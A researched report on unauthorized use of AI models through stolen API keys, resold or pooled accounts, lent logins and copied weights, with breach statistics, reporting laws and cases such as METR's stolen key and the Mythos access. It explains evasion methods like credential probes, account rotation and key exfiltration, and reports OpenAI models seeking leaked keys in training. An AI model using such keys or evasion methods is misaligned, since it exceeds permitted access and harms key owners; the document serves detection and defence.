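# Detecting and tracing unauthorized use of AI models through leaked access

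## How access to AI models leaks, and who is in a position to notice

Large language models are programs that write text, including code, in response to a written request, or prompt. The best known, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on machines owned by their developers or by cloud companies, and customers use them over the internet. Access costs money, and the companies refuse it to some people and some countries. People now trade in leaked access, which here means any working way to use a model that has reached someone not entitled to it. It may be a customer's key, an account in a false name, the address of a server that its owner left unsecured, or a copy of the model itself. Such use is hard to detect mainly because a request made with leaked access looks much like any other, and when someone uses a copied model, the developer doesn't receive the requests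 at all.

### Requests, bills and logs

The provider is the company that runs a model and can see the requests sent to it. Usually the provider is also the developer, though cloud services such as Amazon's Bedrock run models that other firms built. A program that uses a hosted model must attach an API (application programming interface) key to every request. The key is a secret string that the provider issues to a customer, called the key owner. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the provider's server handles a request. The server checks that the key or login is valid, identifies the account it belongs to, and looks up that account's permissions and remaining allowance. It then passes the prompt to the model, returns the answer and charges the use to the account. None of these steps establishes who sent the request, so a key works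 for anyone who has it.

Providers charge for each token, a small chunk of text, in both the prompt and the answer. Unit 42, the threat-research and incident-response team at Palo Alto Networks, points out that many providers don't cap an account's usage because a cap might interrupt a customer's automated work. Providers bill periodically, so a key owner who waits for the bill may learn of a theft long after it began.

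Logs are quicker, but what they hold depends on settings. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) examines an intrusion into an Amazon cloud account. Amazon's general activity log recorded the time of each call to a model, the credentials used, the caller's internet address and the model's name. It left out the prompt and the answer, which Amazon stores only if the customer has switched on separate logging. Without that, a key's owner can find out that a stranger called the model but not what the stranger wanted from it. The intruders checked this setting first, and the makers of a forwarding program that turned up in the attack state that it will not use any Amazon key with prompt logging on.

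All of this assumes that a provider runs the model. But anyone with suitable hardware and a copy of a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, can run it themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, describes criminals who download openly published models such as GLM and DeepSeek and run them on rented servers, where no provider checks requests, keeps logs or closes accounts. A stolen copy of a secret model would run in the same way.

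### The resale trade

Stolen access is valuable because the thief uses the model and the key owner pays. Brucato's May 2024 report named this practice LLMjacking. Researchers at the cloud-security company Sysdig coined the term, according to the company's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024). Brucato also estimated a victim's potential losses. Amazon then let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute with the model Claude 2, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens. A thief running at that limit would cost the victim $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Doing so in four of Amazon's regions at once would cost $46,080 a day. Actual losses have since exceeded this calculated maximum. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has seen charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. At some organizations,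 the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access.

People use leaked access for different purposes. Some of the intruders Sysdig watched had not checked whether prompt logging was on, so Sysdig could read what they typed. About 95% of it was role-play, most of that sexual. One user was a student in Russia, where Amazon restricts its services, who wanted help with a diploma project. Pogorelec describes a more worrying user, who buys an automated hacking tool, pastes stolen keys into a control panel and points the tool at a list of targets.

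Many users don't steal access themselves but buy it from a transfer station, a grey-market service that resells access to AI models through pooled accounts and keys, some of them stolen. Unit 42 describes how one works. The seller advertises on a marketplace such as Taobao and sells its own credits. The customer sends prompts to the seller's server, where software (often one of two free programs, new-api and one-api) picks a real credential from the pool, forwards the prompt to the provider and returns the answer. The same software switches between credentials, manages customers' accounts and disguises where requests come from. Qian writes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that customers only have to change one address in a program's settings and pay in yuan, sometimes a tenth of the official price. The business is fairly open. An occupant of a Beijing office building told reporters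 for The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were in it.

Sources differ on how the sellers can charge so little. Unit 42 attributes much of it to theft, since buying tokens at full price and reselling them at a discount would lose money. Qian describes a wider range of methods. Operators open accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 of free credit, buy other people's unused allowances, exploit educational and corporate discounts, or split one $200 subscription among several customers. Some pay for accounts with stolen cards, though Qian found it difficult to verify how large a share that is. Some also cheat customers by answering from a cheaper model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 such intermediaries, or relays, not all of them illicit. It found answers that differed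 from the official model's at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The sample is small, and the differences could come from altered instructions rather than a swapped model.

The mix of sources matters a good deal for detection. The owner of a stolen key will eventually see a bill, but an account farmed for free credit has no such owner, so the provider may well be the only one who could notice the abuse.

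### Stolen keys

Keys leak when developers leave them in shared folders and public code, or when criminals steal them with phishing messages or with malware that searches a machine for passwords. Unit 42 also describes malicious packages of reusable code that copy the credentials of any developer who installs them and then infect whatever that developer publishes. The victims of key theft include METR, an organization that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

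Many keys sit inside finished apps, where anyone with the right tool can read them. In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein searched files uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-checking site, and extracted 647 different keys, most of them from Android apps, but about 99.5% of the keys no longer worked. Fishbein suspects that providers search the same site for their own keys and cancel what they find, although many of the files were old and some keys may have expired.

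A thief can use a model without having the key. Companies often run a gateway, a server that stores their keys and forwards their employees' requests, and Fishbein found gateways that accepted requests from anyone who had the address. Sysdig now counts use through exposed servers as LLMjacking too. This case is difficult for the provider because the stranger's requests come from the customer's own server with the customer's own key.

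When a key is stolen, the provider, the key's owner and outsiders each see different evidence. The provider receives every request and can compare one customer with thousands of others, so it is well placed to notice when a key that used to send a few hundred requests a day from one office starts sending a million from several countries. But it doesn't know why usage rose, and the customer may have launched a product that morning. The owner knows that no product was launched, but it has only the bill and whatever logs it has switched on, and it will notice the theft only if it checks them. An outsider such as a security researcher may find the key in public code, or find a transfer station's price list, without being able to tell whether anyone has used the key or whose keys supply the station.

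### Contractors, resellers and false customers

Access can also leak through an authorized user. A contractor with a working login may lend it to a friend or use it for another client. The provider then sees the expected account doing roughly the expected kind of work, perhaps from the expected address. Only the employer knows what the contractor was supposed to be doing, and outsiders can't see the account's activity.

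Resellers can also make many customers look like one to the provider. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested five freely available programs for running a relay and found that none of them, by default, gave each customer a separate credential with the provider. Pooled traffic alone is poor evidence of theft, because honest relays also pool their customers and sometimes have little choice. Anthropic, for instance, allows an organization at most 100 isolated workspaces, so a relay with more customers than that must put some of them in the same workspace.

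False customers do the reverse and make one user look like many. Hou and colleagues studied 513 open-source projects that turn the free allowances of chat websites and coding tools into a general-purpose supply of model access. Across these projects they traced 1,588 separate routes to a model, and 304 of the routes included a way to choose or rotate among accounts. Each request passes the provider's checks, and only the combined usage breaks the rules. Most routes also copy the messages that the provider's own website or app would send. Identity checks are of limited help. Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass them in person, and Fishbein describes payment services that take cryptocurrency and fund an account on the user's behalf, so that the payment can be traced only as far as the service.

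Here the key owner, if there is one, is often the culprit and won't report anything. The provider sees the relay's internet address instead of the user's, and has to infer which accounts belong together from timing, payment details or the content of prompts. Outsiders can notice resale more easily than a stolen key, because resellers have to advertise and a researcher can become a customer. But a customer sees only the model's responses and can't tell which account carried the request. The same pools of accounts are also used for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists distillation among the abuses the company has disrupted.

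### Copied weights

When someone copies a model's files, the developer's one good chance to notice is while the files are leaving its network. Afterwards the copy runs elsewhere and sends nothing back to the developer, and there is no key owner who might notice unexpected charges. Whoever notices the copy in use will probably be an outsider who comes across the running model or its output, and may not know what it is.

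Fishbein's survey of unprotected servers found a leaked model by accident. Two of the servers ran Jan, a desktop program for using models at home, and one of them showed a list of 35 models to anyone who queried it. The list included miqu-70b, a leaked prototype that the French developer Mistral never officially released. The server was offline within a week. Fishbein could recognize the model because it still had a well-known name and was on a computer open to the internet. A careful thief would rename the model and restrict access to the computer.

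### From exposure to cut-off

A leak involves four events. Exposure is when an unauthorized person could first obtain the means of access, for example because a developer published code with a key in it. First misuse is when an unauthorized person first uses it. Discovery is when the key owner or the provider learns of the misuse, and cut-off is when the access stops working. Dwell time, the time an intruder goes undiscovered, runs from first misuse to discovery. It excludes the time a key was exposed but unused and the time the victim took to act on the discovery.

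These intervals can differ greatly. Unit 42 has handled cases in which a transfer station began using an exposed key within minutes, but discovery and containment came only after nearly a million dollars in charges. The billing cycle gives a rough idea of how much a slow discovery can cost. A thief who spent at Brucato's ceiling of $46,080 a day from the first day of a 30-day cycle would run up about $1.4 million before the invoice went out.

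Investigators can easily date the first misuse too late. The intruders in Brucato's case began by asking the model for an answer of minus one tokens, which is impossible. The error message confirmed that the credentials worked, and the model generated no text. Anyone who dates the intrusion from the first unusual charge will miss this step and underestimate how long the intruders went undetected.

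How effectively a developer can cut off access depends on the type of leak. Cancelling a stolen key stops anyone from using it. Closing a reseller's account may achieve little because, according to Qian, the suppliers can have a replacement running within hours. A developer cannot remotely cut off the use of copied weights, so discovering that kind of leak early is less useful.

### Detection, tracing and the methods for each

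Detection means noticing that unauthorized use is happening or has happened, and tracing means working out which key, account, recipient or person it came through. A provider that detects misuse of a stolen key has already traced it to the key, because every request includes one, but may still not know who is using it. With a leaked file, the difficulty may instead be finding the source, because a developer that recognizes its own model on a stranger's server still has to work out which of the people who once had the file leaked it.

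Most detection methods compare activity with a baseline, a record of normal use, and all of them can wrongly flag innocent users. Even a low false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a test wrongly flags, can overwhelm an investigator with false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, thieves are using 1,000 of them, and a test catches all 1,000 with a false positive rate of 1%. The test will also flag 9,990 honest customers, so about ten in eleven alarms will be false.

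Four methods are in use or under study. Anomaly detection flags usage that departs from its baseline, for instance in volume, hours of activity or the addresses that requests come from. The provider and the key owner can each run it on the records they hold.

A canary credential is a key that looks valid but that no legitimate process uses. Its owner plants it where an intruder would look and treats any attempt to use it as an alarm.

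An output watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider puts into generated text by slightly favouring some words over others. Readers do not notice it, but someone with the secret key can test for it wherever the text turns up.

A weight mark is a feature that a developer builds into a model to recognize copies of it, such as a peculiar answer to a secret question. Researchers also look for natural fingerprints, which are features that nobody added on purpose but that a model's copies and descendants inherit.

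## Breach statistics: how long intruders go unnoticed

Security companies have published dwell times for years, mostly for ordinary break-ins to company networks. Dwell time is how long an organization takes to notice an intruder. Reports covering roughly 2025 give typical dwell times of three days, 14 days and 183 days. Much of the difference comes from which cases each company counted and how it averaged them.

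### Dwell times from investigators' own cases

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks during 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, so about half of the intruders went unnoticed for longer than two weeks. The median was up from 11 days in 2024 but far below the 146 days reported for 2015 in SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

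Some intruders go unnoticed for much longer. The median was 122 days, about four months, both for espionage cases and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and then use the logins their employers give them. Those workers are probably the closest match in these statistics to the false customers and lent logins that AI providers face, because the victim issued the access itself and the activity looks like work.

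The median could have risen from 11 days to 14 without companies getting worse at noticing intruders. Mandiant found that victims detected the intrusion themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% the year before. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups it observed. A larger share of patient intruders will raise the median even if companies catch each type of intruder as fast as before. Better detection can raise it too, because finding a two-year-old intrusion adds a long case to the count.

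Outsiders such as the police or a security firm alerted the victim in 34% of cases, and the attackers did so in 14%. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives the median dwell time as nine days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 days when someone else reported it. Outsiders mostly report intrusions that the victim's own monitoring missed, and those are likely to be stealthier, so the 16-day difference doesn't show how much time good internal monitoring saves.

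Ransomware shortens the overall figures because criminals who lock a company's files want the company to know. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the company learned of the intrusion from the attackers rather than by detecting it. Someone using a stolen key to a language model, by contrast, has good reason to stay hidden.

The security company Sophos reports shorter times. Its *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyses 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 84% of them at organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median dwell time was three days. About 69% of the cases came from customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring, and their median was two days. For organizations that brought in its incident-response team, the median was five days, or six if the attack didn't involve ransomware.

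The gap between two days and five suggests that monitoring helps, though the two groups of customers may differ in other ways. A monitoring service also opens cases on minor intrusions that an unmonitored company would never notice. The sample also depends on which services Sophos sells. Sophos counted four times as many attempts to take over business email accounts as a year earlier, and suspects this was because it had started offering investigations by the hour. Its analysts also left out incidents they couldn't clarify, which may have removed some of the longest ones, since old intrusions are harder to reconstruct.

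Both companies had trouble with missing logs. Sophos found firewalls that kept records for only seven days by default, and in some cases for only 24 hours. In 42% of its cases, investigators could establish that the attacker had working credentials but not how the attacker got them, and the credentials may have been stolen long before the break-in. Mandiant describes intrusions with a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM that lasted 393 days on average. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so their logs would miss roughly the first 300 days of an intrusion that long. An investigator with no other evidence could easily date the break-in too late, and so could the owner of an AI key whose log starts after the theft.

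### Why IBM's figure is half a year

The longest times come from an annual study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM sponsors the study and analyses its results. The 2026 edition, which IBM (2026) announced in July, covers 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. They took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Headlines usually give the total, 247 days, but dwell time ends at discovery, so the 183 days are comparable to Mandiant's 14 days.

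In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), breaches through compromised credentials took 186 days to identify, only slightly longer than the 181 days for all breaches, even though an intruder with stolen credentials logs in like anyone else. Both groups took 60 days to contain. *The Rising Cost of Trusted Access* (2026), from Enzoic, which sells password screening, cites figures from the next edition of IBM's report, in which the abuse of a valid account took 179 days to identify and 64 to contain. The two editions label the category differently, so the apparent seven-day improvement in identification may not be real.

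Much of the gap between 14 days and 183 may arise because Mandiant and Sophos report medians, which a few extreme cases barely affect, while the IBM study reports means. If nine intrusions each last 14 days and a tenth lasts 800, the median is 14 days and the mean is about 93.

The two headline figures, a median dwell time of 14 days and a mean of 183, could describe the same set of intrusions. For example, they would be consistent if dwell times followed a lognormal distribution, a common curve for quantities that are usually small and occasionally enormous, with about 13% of intrusions lasting more than 180 days. The two samples differ, but this hypothetical calculation shows that neither figure has to be wrong.

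The samples differ partly because the IBM study includes accidents. In the 2025 edition, IBM attributed 26% of breaches to human error and 23% to IT failure. But leaving out the accidents would probably widen the gap, because companies identified breaches caused by employee error in 162 days on average and those caused by system error in 167, faster than most malicious breaches.

The methods also differ. Mandiant and Sophos date events from investigations they worked on, while Ponemon's researchers interview people at the breached organizations, 3,470 of them for the 2025 edition. The dates from these interviews may be unreliable. Across the nine causes of breach that IBM compared, the average time to identify a breach ranged only from 162 to 196 days. Physical theft or a physical security problem took 162 days, which seems oddly long and is close to the 194 days for a malicious insider.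 The overall average has also stayed between 181 and 212 days in every edition since 2017. Perhaps people who reconstruct a date for an interviewer tend to settle on about half a year. Ponemon's study is therefore weak evidence about how long any particular kind of stolen access goes unnoticed.

| Source | Cases | Measure | Days to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | 661 cases, mostly at smaller firms | Median | 3 |
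| Mandiant | Targeted attacks investigated in 2025 | Median | 14 |
| Mandiant | Espionage cases; North Korean IT-worker cases | Median for each | 122 |
| Enzoic, citing IBM's 2026 study | Breaches through valid accounts | Mean | 179 |
| SecureWorld, citing IBM's 2026 study | 602 breached organizations | Mean | 183 |

More than 20% of the organizations in the 2026 edition of the IBM study reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier. According to IBM, the most common causes were badly configured cloud services and compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, at 27% each. The 20% figure covers more than leaked access, because the category also includes tampering with training data and extracting sensitive information from a model, according to the law firm Baker Donelson in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

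Baker Donelson reports that, among organizations that had recently suffered a breach, 46% secure the credentials that software uses in their AI systems, such as API keys, and 36% of those that do also monitor how the credentials are used. This suggests that about one in six of the organizations surveyed would have a chance of noticing a stolen AI key from a change in its use. Organizations without a recent breach may do better.

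### The intrusions that nobody finds

These collections include only intrusions that someone discovered. The median for all intrusions must therefore be longer than the published medians, by an amount that depends on how many go undiscovered.

In a hypothetical set of 100 intrusions, victims eventually discover 60, with a median dwell time of 14 days, and never discover the other 40. Ranking all 100 from shortest to longest, with the undiscovered ones at the end, puts the median at about the 50th intrusion, which is also the 50th of the 60 discovered ones. The median for all intrusions therefore equals the 83rd percentile of the discovered ones, which is about 125 days on the lognormal curve from the earlier calculation. The published median would still be 14 days, because it covers only the discovered intrusions.

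The result depends heavily on the share of intrusions that victims find. If they find 80 of the 100, the overall median is at the 62.5th percentile of the discovered cases, or about 29 days on the same curve. If they find fewer than half, the median intrusion is never discovered, so there is no median number of days. Nobody knows the real share, and the published statistics aren't enough to work it out.

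An intruder had access to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's copy of REDCap, a program that researchers use to collect survey and clinical-trial data, from September 20, 2023 to February 3, 2026. Zero Hunt's *Mandiant Says Dwell Time Is 14 Days. UNMC's Was 858* (2026) puts this at 858 days, but the dates are 867 days apart. The center took the program offline after the software's maker warned of a security flaw, and discovered the unauthorized access only in the examination that followed. Its own monitoring hadn't detected the intrusion. Without the warning, the intrusion might still be undetected and missing from breach statistics.

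The center notified 26,937 people that their data might have been exposed, but its investigators couldn't establish whether the intruder had taken anything. Zero Hunt, which sells equipment for monitoring network traffic, argues that such equipment would have caught the intruder, which is possible but untested. Its explanation of why the usual security software misses such cases is more persuasive. That software checks for newly installed programs and movement between machines, but an intruder can read data through the application itself without doing either. Someone sending requests to a language model with a stolen key also doesn't need to install a program or move between machines.

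### From networks to models

After breaking into a network, the intruders in these statistics usually have more work to do before they can cause much damage. In the cases Sophos studied, they first tried to reach the directory that controls a company's accounts a median of 3.4 hours after getting in. Those who stole data did so about 79 hours after the attack began, so a company that noticed within a day could often have stopped the theft. A person with a working key to a model can ask for help with malicious code in the first request and may get an answer within seconds. Detecting the misuse a day later would not prevent that harm, but it would limit how much more the person could do.

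Financial harm builds up more slowly, and dwell time is a more useful guide to it. Brucato calculated that a stolen cloud account could cost its owner up to $46,080 a day. At that rate, an intruder who went unnoticed for the median 14 days would cost the victim about $645,000, and one who went unnoticed for 122 days would cost $5.6 million. A thief who spends that much is likely to be caught sooner than a typical network intruder, because the charges are a warning sign that most break-ins don't produce. Someone who sends only a few dozen requests a day through someone else's key is much harder to notice.

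Criminals can also pass on access faster than anyone can react. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that when one group breaks in and another takes over, the median time to the hand-off was 22 seconds in 2025, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. The hand-off is often automated. SecurityWeek explains that the first group's software may install the second group's tools as part of the break-in. Even a victim who responds within an hour may already have two intruders to remove. The owner of a stolen key would face the same difficulty if a resale service added the key to its pool automatically.

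The breach figures apply most directly to theft of a model's weights, since an outside thief would normally have to break into the developer's network and copy files out of it. In the Sophos cases that involved data theft, the data left the network a little under two hours before anyone detected the attack. That is a short delay, but for weights it may be as bad as a delay of two months. Weight files are larger than most stolen data and take longer to move, which gives a developer somewhat more time.

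Discovery doesn't always end an intrusion. Sophos describes a company where an attacker used fake login pages to capture employees' passwords and the tokens that keep a user logged in. The company was slow to reset the stolen credentials, and nearly a week later the attacker sent a new round of fake messages from another employee's account. A token stolen at the start still worked, so the attacker didn't have to pass a second login check. By default, such tokens last 90 days. A stolen API key is easier to cancel, but the owner has to know which key it is and be willing to interrupt legitimate work that depends on it.

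### When the law requires a report

Recent laws require AI developers to report serious incidents within deadlines that are short compared with these dwell times. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks signatories for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights.

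The reporting deadlines in California, New York and the EU code all run from when the developer knows about the incident, however long ago it began. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident, and the EU code counts from when the developer becomes aware that its model is involved. New York counts from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's announcement of the signing in December 2025. An alarm about odd usage may not be enough to determine that, so a developer could spend weeks investigating before New York's 72 hours begin.

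Much leaked access also falls outside these rules. Under SB 53, unauthorized access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Running up charges on a stolen key wouldn't qualify. The key's owner may be the first to notice the misuse, but the act doesn't require the owner to report it.

The deadlines therefore limit how long a developer may wait to report an incident after discovering it, but not how long the discovery may take. A developer that discovered a reportable incident after 14 days could report it to California on day 29 and still be on time. If the discovery took as long as it did in Nebraska, a report on day 882 would also be on time.

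## Case reports: stolen keys and borrowed access

Breach statistics combine leaked AI access with many other kinds of intrusion and give no separate figure for how long it goes undetected, so individual cases are the next best evidence. In the best documented cases with clear dates, someone used the access for between two days and three weeks before the victim knew. In most cases, an outsider was the first to report it.

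### Three weeks on METR's key

The most candid account by a victim comes from the model-testing organization METR (2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) on a server rented personally from Amazon. The researcher meant to let people reach the server over the internet only after they logged in through Google. But the app's code, mostly written by an AI model, had a flaw that silently disabled the login. For several days, anyone who found the address could use the agents.

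METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching public lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. Researchers can study this kind of search with decoy addresses. The theft took little skill, since the attacker asked an agent for its API key and got it. The attacker also added a login credential to the server to get back in later, then used the key for three weeks. METR estimates that the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which is roughly $28,600 a day.

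The key gave access only to models that any customer can use. METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards. It keeps those keys behind separate barriers. The researcher had no access to them, and METR believes the attacker didn't reach them. Three weeks of unnoticed use of one of those keys would have been far more serious than the financial cost.

METR gives three reasons for not noticing the unauthorized use. Its staff run very large tests, particularly on models about to be released, and these produce a constant stream of odd errors. Many are rate-limit errors, which mean that a key has exceeded the most it may use in a given time, but they appear even when usage isn't high, and staff had got used to ignoring them. A thief who uses up a key's allowance causes the same errors, because the provider starts refusing the owner's requests too. METR's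 internal usage dashboard might have helped staff tell the difference, but it didn't show rate-limited requests to all its users. Finally, the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR had no bill to check and no budget to exhaust. It also couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key.

A small start-up in Mexico that usually spent about $180 a month received a bill for $82,314 after two days of unauthorized use of Google's Gemini. That is about $41,000 a day, only 1.4 times the rate at METR, where the unauthorized use lasted three weeks. The start-up normally spent about $6 a day, so the thief multiplied its usage nearly 7,000 times. METR hasn't published its normal usage, but if it were $20,000 a day, the thief would have raised the total to less than two and a half times the usual level, which a large evaluation could easily do too.

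Two cases can't separate the effect of a high baseline from the effect of having no bill. They do suggest that how soon anyone notices a theft depends less on the amount stolen than on how that amount compares with the owner's normal usage. Two days was also too slow for the start-up. At an even rate of spending, a limit of ten times its usual monthly bill would have stopped the thief in just over an hour. It is harder to set such a limit for a customer with irregular usage, a problem that controlled tests of alarm thresholds address.

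METR's staff eventually realized that the increase in usage didn't come from any evaluation. They traced it to the researcher's server, copied the server's contents for examination, shut it down, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR then alerted the AI company that had supplied the credits. The company had either not noticed the theft or mistaken the traffic for METR's own. That mistake would have been understandable, because an organization that tests models for dangerous abilities routinely sends huge bursts of strange requests, which makes it one of the hardest customers for a provider to judge.

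Some of METR's fixes make theft less likely. It tightened its rules on putting METR credentials on other people's machines, and it now reviews the security of any app that a researcher wants to make public. Other fixes are meant to reduce how long a stolen key goes unnoticed. METR has cut down on meaningless alerts, recorded more of its API usage, begun monitoring keys for unusual activity, and added spending alerts "where possible", a qualification that matters because the stolen key didn't allow a spending limit.

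METR has also made its credentials expire sooner, which limits the use of a stolen key even if nobody notices the theft. A seven-day expiry would have ended the misuse in this case at least two weeks earlier, unless the attacker, who could still log in to the server, had taken the replacement key.

### Warnings from outsiders

METR's second incident began in early May 2026, when someone told the organization that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to advanced models. METR then watched the attackers try passwords leaked from other websites, send fake messages to its staff, and scan new services as METR put them online. The attackers relied heavily on AI agents to search for weaknesses. METR turned off nearly all of its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attackers had got.

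One of those public services, a website where anyone can read transcripts of METR's tests, had a serious flaw. The site accepted database queries that should have returned only public material, but a bug also let users read unpublished results. METR had accidentally stored some output from non-public models in the same database. It took the site down with the other services, then put it back online a few days later without having noticed the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the site offline again and paid a reward.

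The attackers had probed the same service in passing before METR knew about the campaign. METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug, and argues that they would have been very unlikely to exploit it and find the sensitive transcripts without causing any error messages. That reasoning seems sound, though it depends on METR's logs being complete. More troubling, METR had just examined its public services under threat of attack and still restored one that was vulnerable.

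*Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) uses the victim's disclosure to describe an October 2026 case in which an AI provider gave the warning. The victim, Comet, makes Opik, a platform for testing and monitoring AI applications. Opik needs API keys to have one model grade another's answers. Between October 24 and 26, an intruder used a key belonging to an inactive user account to enter some of Comet's internal test workspaces, then exploited a flaw in Opik's settings to take 29 of the keys that Comet itself uses for OpenAI and Anthropic.

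Comet hasn't explained exactly how the intruder extracted the keys, but Brinsa infers a likely method from the fix, which makes users type their key again whenever they change the address to which Opik sends requests. Opik hides saved keys, but before the fix it apparently let users change that address while keeping the stored key. An intruder could therefore have entered the address of their own server and waited for Opik to send the key there.

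Comet learned of the intrusion when an AI provider reported unusual activity. The developers merged a repair into Opik's public code on October 26, so Comet must have known within three days of the intruder's arrival, far sooner than METR did. This is the best evidence among these cases that a provider can notice stolen keys before their owner does. Brinsa doesn't report what the provider saw. It may have been the volume of requests, where they came from, or a simultaneous change in the use of many keys belonging to one company, so it is hard to tell whether the provider would have caught the theft of a single key.

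Comet says that the intruder took none of its customers' keys, but breaches at similar services have put customers' keys at risk. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* describes a break-in at Braintrust, another platform for evaluating AI, where hackers reached an Amazon account and the AI keys that Braintrust stored. Braintrust discovered the intrusion on May 4, 2026, again after a report of suspicious behaviour, and emailed its customers the next day to tell them to replace their keys. In October, a breach at OpenCode Console may have exposed its users' keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. The owner of a key exposed this way has not been careless and cannot see the break-in. Until the service discovers and discloses it, the owner's only evidence is a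 change in how the key is used.

A warning also has to reach someone who will act on it. In 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a working key in code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, sent the employee an automated alert on March 2. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the key still worked 59 days later, on April 30, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team asked GitGuardian to report the leak through a bug-reporting programme, and the code disappeared from GitHub within hours.

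The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, including unreleased versions of xAI's Grok and some that appeared to have been trained on SpaceX and Tesla data. KrebsOnSecurity reports no actual misuse, so the 59 days are a period of exposure, not a dwell time. The leak was detected quickly, but the response was delayed because the alert went only to the person who had leaked the key. KrebsOnSecurity later reported that someone had published a second xAI key, which gave access to more than four dozen models.

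Deleting a published key doesn't stop it from working. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the makers of LiteLLM, a free tool that many AI developers use, accidentally published a file containing the master key to one of their internal tools. They removed the file but never cancelled the key. In October an attacker used the key to gain control of the project's code and released a version of LiteLLM that stole its users' credentials. The malicious version was available for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. About four and a half hours after uploading it, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use.

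The master key was therefore exposed for about five months before the attack, while the credentials of LiteLLM's users were in use within hours of their theft. An owner who sees no misuse in the first few weeks after a leak can't conclude that nobody has the key. The finder may also be an AI model. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its own models had used leaked keys during training, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*.

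### Borrowed access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but offered it only to a limited number of organizations because it considered the model capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and on a person familiar with the matter, who feared reprisals. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) notes that the group had access before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

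One member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, which gave the group a legitimate way into a system where the model was available. Fortune (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, explains that the members found the model by guessing its location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. The Next Web, in *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, reports that they guessed the model's web address.

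The published accounts don't make clear whether the contractor's account had permission to use Mythos, which affects how easily Anthropic could have noticed the group. If it didn't, Anthropic could have caught the group on its first request by comparing each request with a list of approved users. If it did, the group's requests would have been harder to detect because they would have looked like the contractor's own work, as is usual with a lent login.

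The content of the group's requests probably did little to reveal the unauthorized access. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the coverage, reports that the group used the model regularly but not for hacking, partly to avoid detection by Anthropic. Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, so requests for help with an attack were the obvious thing to monitor, and someone who asked only harmless questions would have had a good chance of going unnoticed.

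Anthropic's response suggests that it hadn't noticed the access before someone reported it. The company told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems and had found no sign of any effect on its own, but it didn't say that it had already detected the group. Bloomberg also reported that the group still had access at publication. Neither point is conclusive, because companies sometimes leave intruders connected while studying them and would have no reason to tell a reporter. VKTR, a trade publication, later noted that Anthropic had still not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut the group off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities.

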